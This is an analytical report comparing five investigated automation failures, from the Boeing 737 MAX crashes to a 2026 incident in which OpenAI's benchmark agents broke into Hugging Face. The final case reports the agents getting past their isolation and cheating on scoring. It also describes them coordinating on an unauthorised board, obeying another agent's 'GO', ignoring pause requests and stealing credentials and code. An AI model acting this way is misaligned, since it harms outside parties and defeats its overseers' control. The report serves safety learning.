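Five investigated events cover a wide range of technologies and autonomy levels. They are the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 (counted as one event because the same software was involved in both), Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012, an Uber test car's fatal collision with a pedestrian in 2018, a Cruise car's dragging of a pedestrian in 2023, and the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The same six questions apply to each: what technology the system used, how much it could do alone, what triggered the failure, what the system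 did wrong, why no person stopped it in time, and how far the harm spread.

### A written rule that relied on one sensor

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

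Both planes had MCAS, rule-based software that pushes the nose down when a sensor reading indicates that the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without pilot input. The 737 MAX has two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee's account of Flight 610, puts the difference between the two sensors at about 21 degrees while the plane was still on the runway. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and it did so again each time the pilots corrected it. The captain kept control for a while by countering each push with enough nose-up trim. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who did not trim enough and pulled on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force as the plane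 descended.

MCAS followed its rule throughout. In Skraaning and Jamieson's terms, this was a systemic failure. It was also a design error, because the rule did not check the reading against the other sensor.

The pilots could have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the electric trim, as the crew on the plane's previous flight did when they had the same fault. A third pilot riding in that cockpit had warned them that the plane was diving, and the captain switched off the electric trim and flew to Jakarta by hand. Afterwards he logged three warnings from the displays, but not that the stick shaker (a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall) had activated or that he had needed to switch off the trim. The engineer worked from the log, and KNKT found that the procedures he followed for those warnings could not have detected a biased angle sensor.

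The next crew did not discuss the earlier problems before take-off. During the flight, the first officer found a checklist procedure about four minutes after the captain first asked for it. Air traffic control gave the crew eight heading instructions after they reported a flight control problem, partly because they had not declared an emergency.

A message warning that the two sensors disagreed would have helped the crew and the engineer. The certified design included this message, but a software error made it appear only on planes with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing learned of the error after the MAX entered service, judged that it was not a safety problem, and planned to fix it in the next display software update.

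The safety assessment of MCAS also relied on assumptions about how pilots would respond. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed US guidance, which assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but that the Lion Air pilots took longer. KNKT concluded that these assumptions were wrong once MCAS activated repeatedly.

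Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the pilots' performance. KNKT named nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor and the incomplete log, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. Flightradar24 reports that the Ethiopian investigators gave MCAS alone as the probable cause of the second crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board objected that they had paid too little attention to human performance, and NTSB (2023) repeated and extended its comments a month later. If MCAS alone was the cause, the remedy is a better rule for MCAS, but if human performance also contributed, pilots need better training too. Boeing changed both the rule and the training. MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column.

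### Old code on one server in eight

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges without human approval. On 1 August 2012, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the cause to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The function had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and a technician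 forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

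Knight had a chance to find the mistake before it caused any trading losses. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read such messages.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions soon after the opening. Their monitoring tool could not block orders, did not display the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. One of the accounts holding these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

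The harm spread beyond Knight. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. Knight paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges, the first under a rule on controls for firms with direct market access (SEC, 2013). It neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

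### A test car that kept changing its mind about an object

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's driving system, which used machine learning to identify objects and programmed rules to decide how to respond. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report uses the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before impact.

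The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the car's path.

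With 1.2 seconds left, the system concluded that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The wait made a large difference. At 43 mph, or about 19 metres per second, the car was about 23 metres away. If it had braked immediately at 7 m/s², its speed at impact would have been:

√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23) ≈ 6.8 m/s

That is about 15 mph. The car hit her at 39 mph. The 15 mph estimate is optimistic, because brakes take a moment to reach full force.

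Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's later simulations of the crash with that braking on, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 runs and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact, and the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before it. The Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash, and managers rarely watched the footage from the cameras that filmed operators. Trouble with this arrangement was predictable from the laboratory experiments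 on supervision.

### A driverless car that moved after the crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing an intersection, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath, reaching about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and published their findings in January 2024. The car had wrongly registered the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull out of traffic after that kind of crash, which is a sensible way to avoid blocking the road after a minor bump. One of the car's side cameras could see the pedestrian's legs, but the system did not identify them. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known a collision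 had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

No one in the car could step in, and the second movement was probably over before remote staff could have understood the scene. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind.

Much of the damage to Cruise came from what it told the authorities. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. In 2024, NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for crash reports that did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

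### Agents that left their test

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it did not yet know which language model the agents used. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had turned off several safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

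Difficult or impossible tasks seem to have triggered the behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that were stuck asked for help on an unauthorised message board, shared what they found, and searched other companies' systems for solutions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR and Redwood Research's findings on the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every task, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. Most of them already had the right answers, according to OpenAI, but they had read that the scorer also checked how an answer had been found. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not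 check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

Agents also took instructions from one another. One hesitated because its task did not cover someone else's real systems. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained some internal data and credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

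People had several opportunities to stop the agents before this happened:

- In early May, an agent facing a task it could not complete tried to get around its network restrictions.
- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was not necessary.
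- On 5 July, after a service that the agents relied on had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They blocked the known route and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- By 8 July, the agents were online again and had a new message board.
- On 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, another alert led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down.

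The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the software's ability to spot these kinds of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch a different incident.

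### The five events side by side

| Question | Boeing 737 MAX | Knight Capital | Uber, Tempe | Cruise, San Francisco | OpenAI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What technology? | Written rules | Written rules | Learned perception with programmed responses | Learned perception with programmed responses | Language models acting as software agents |
| How much alone? | Moved the tail without asking, against the pilots' inputs | Sent orders without approval | Drove while a person was meant to watch | Drove with no human supervision | Worked for days with no approval of individual steps |
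| What trigger? | A false reading from one sensor | An old switch that activated abandoned code | A person crossing away from a crossing, at night | A person thrown into the car's path | Tasks that no model had solved |
| What went wrong? | Pushed the nose down repeatedly | Kept filling orders that were complete | Misclassified her, then delayed braking | Misread the crash and pulled forward | Looked for answers in other companies' systems |
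| Why did nobody stop it? | Crew did not know the cause, and an incomplete log hid the earlier flight's fault | Unread emails, no automatic limit, no shutdown procedure | Operator was watching her phone, and the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact | Nobody in the car, and only seconds to act | Staff did not connect the warnings, and monitoring was off |
| How far did the harm spread? | 346 deaths, worldwide grounding for 20 months | $460 million, distorted prices in dozens of stocks | One death | One serious injury, 950 cars recalled | Two companies' systems, no reported injuries |

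### Limits on what a system may do

In four of the five events, a simple limit could have contained the harm even if no one understood the fault. MCAS needed a cap on repeated activation, which it now has. Knight could have compared the number of shares its router ordered with the number customers requested, and the SEC cited the lack of such a control as a failing. Cruise could have required its cars to stay put after any collision they could not fully interpret. OpenAI could have required a run to stop once an agent reached the internet.

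The Uber crash is different because limits on what the car could do by itself contributed to it. The one-second wait and the disabled emergency braking would both have been reasonable if the operator had been ready to brake. Reducing a machine's authority shifts work to a person, so it makes people safer only if that person can do the work.

OpenAI's agents did have a limit, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, but unlike the systems in the other cases, they searched for ways past it. MCAS does not search for another way to move the tail when a pilot cuts the trim. Limits on software agents therefore have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. OpenAI now requires safeguards that don't depend on one another, so that a single failure does not defeat them all.

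### Handovers between people and machines

The time people had to react ranged from the 0.2 seconds the Uber operator had after the warning to the two weeks OpenAI had between the June alert and the break-in. Knight's staff had 45 minutes once trading began. More time did little good when people did not understand the problem, as Knight's attempted fix shows.

Some of the worst handovers were between people. The Lion Air captain who had overcome the fault did not tell the next crew how, and OpenAI's responders in July did not have the information another team had seen in May. These failures don't appear in experiments with one person and one machine. They suggest a simple remedy, which is to record what the system did wrong and how someone stopped it, as well as which warning lights came on.

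### Warnings nobody acted on

Warnings came before the harm in at least three of the events, but they are easy to overrate afterwards, when investigators know which ones mattered. Knight's staff received 97 emails that morning of a type they generally ignored, perhaps because earlier ones had been harmless. KNKT provides a rare count of how often one warning occurs, citing 27 cases in Boeing's records of the stick shaker activating during or just after take-off on 737s between 2001 and 2018. Crews turned back in 18 cases, diverted in three and continued to their destination in five, including the flight before the Lion Air crash. The outcome of the remaining case is unknown.

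The previous Lion Air crew's decision to continue was therefore unusual, as KNKT noted. However, a warning usually followed by a safe landing is a poor predictor of a crash, and people who see many such warnings will learn to discount them. OpenAI's on-call staff may have made a similar judgement in June, when a test of hacking ability set off a hacking alert.

### Differences that seem to come from the technology

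Knight's failure was exactly repeatable. The seven servers with the new code worked and the one without it did not, and removing the new code from the seven made them fail too. Investigators could identify the code responsible and when someone had broken it. MCAS was similar, since it responded the same way to a false reading from a single sensor in each of two planes on different continents. Faults like these can affect every copy of a system at once, but engineers can often find them and test the correction.

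Both car crashes began when the car misperceived a situation its designers had not planned for, and no part had broken. A programmed response then made the consequences worse, as Uber's car waited before braking and Cruise's car pulled over. Attributing the crashes only to learned models would miss part of the cause, and a company that retrained its perception models without changing the programmed response would still risk similar crashes.

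OpenAI identified four patterns in its models' behaviour but could not point to one faulty line of code. The patterns were cheating to get a higher score, persisting with impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. Some of the cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, which suggests that training had rewarded them. In a later test, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

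Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of agents competently pursuing a wrong goal, though the goal was modest. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also found that agents got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and forgot earlier objections. The incident gives some support to both sides of the debate about whether capable models fail consistently or erratically, since the group pursued one aim for days while its members behaved inconsistently.

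The accidents involving physical systems killed people, while those involving only software caused financial or data losses. Some of the software losses were also irreversible. Knight could not undo its trades, and Hugging Face can replace stolen credentials but cannot take back copied data.

### What five cases can and cannot establish

A single well-investigated case proves that a failure mode exists, and it can disprove a general claim. Such cases show that a person in the driver's seat may not brake, that a system made only of written rules can lose $460 million in under an hour, and that an isolated test can still harm an outside company.

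None of the five investigations established how common its failure mode is. These events were investigated, by officials or by the company, because they were severe, while thousands of similar systems ran for years without being investigated. Even when the exposure is known, a single event gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. If a fleet has one such accident, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, so the highest plausible rate is about 220 times the lowest. Cruise estimated in its recall notice that a similar crash could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a range that is wide for the same reason.

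Causes are also harder to establish than they look. The earlier Lion Air flight is a valuable comparison because it had the same plane and the same fault but a different outcome. But that crew also had a third pilot and had discussed the plane's problems with an engineer before take-off, and any of these differences could have saved them.

The similarities between the events may come partly from how they were investigated. The SEC was enforcing a rule about controls, so it found missing controls. KNKT investigates only to improve safety and does not assign blame. Cruise and OpenAI each paid for or wrote the main account of their own failure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period left out the May and June warnings and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own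 cluster.

METR has since asked for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions METR wants them to answer, including whether specific training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts first.
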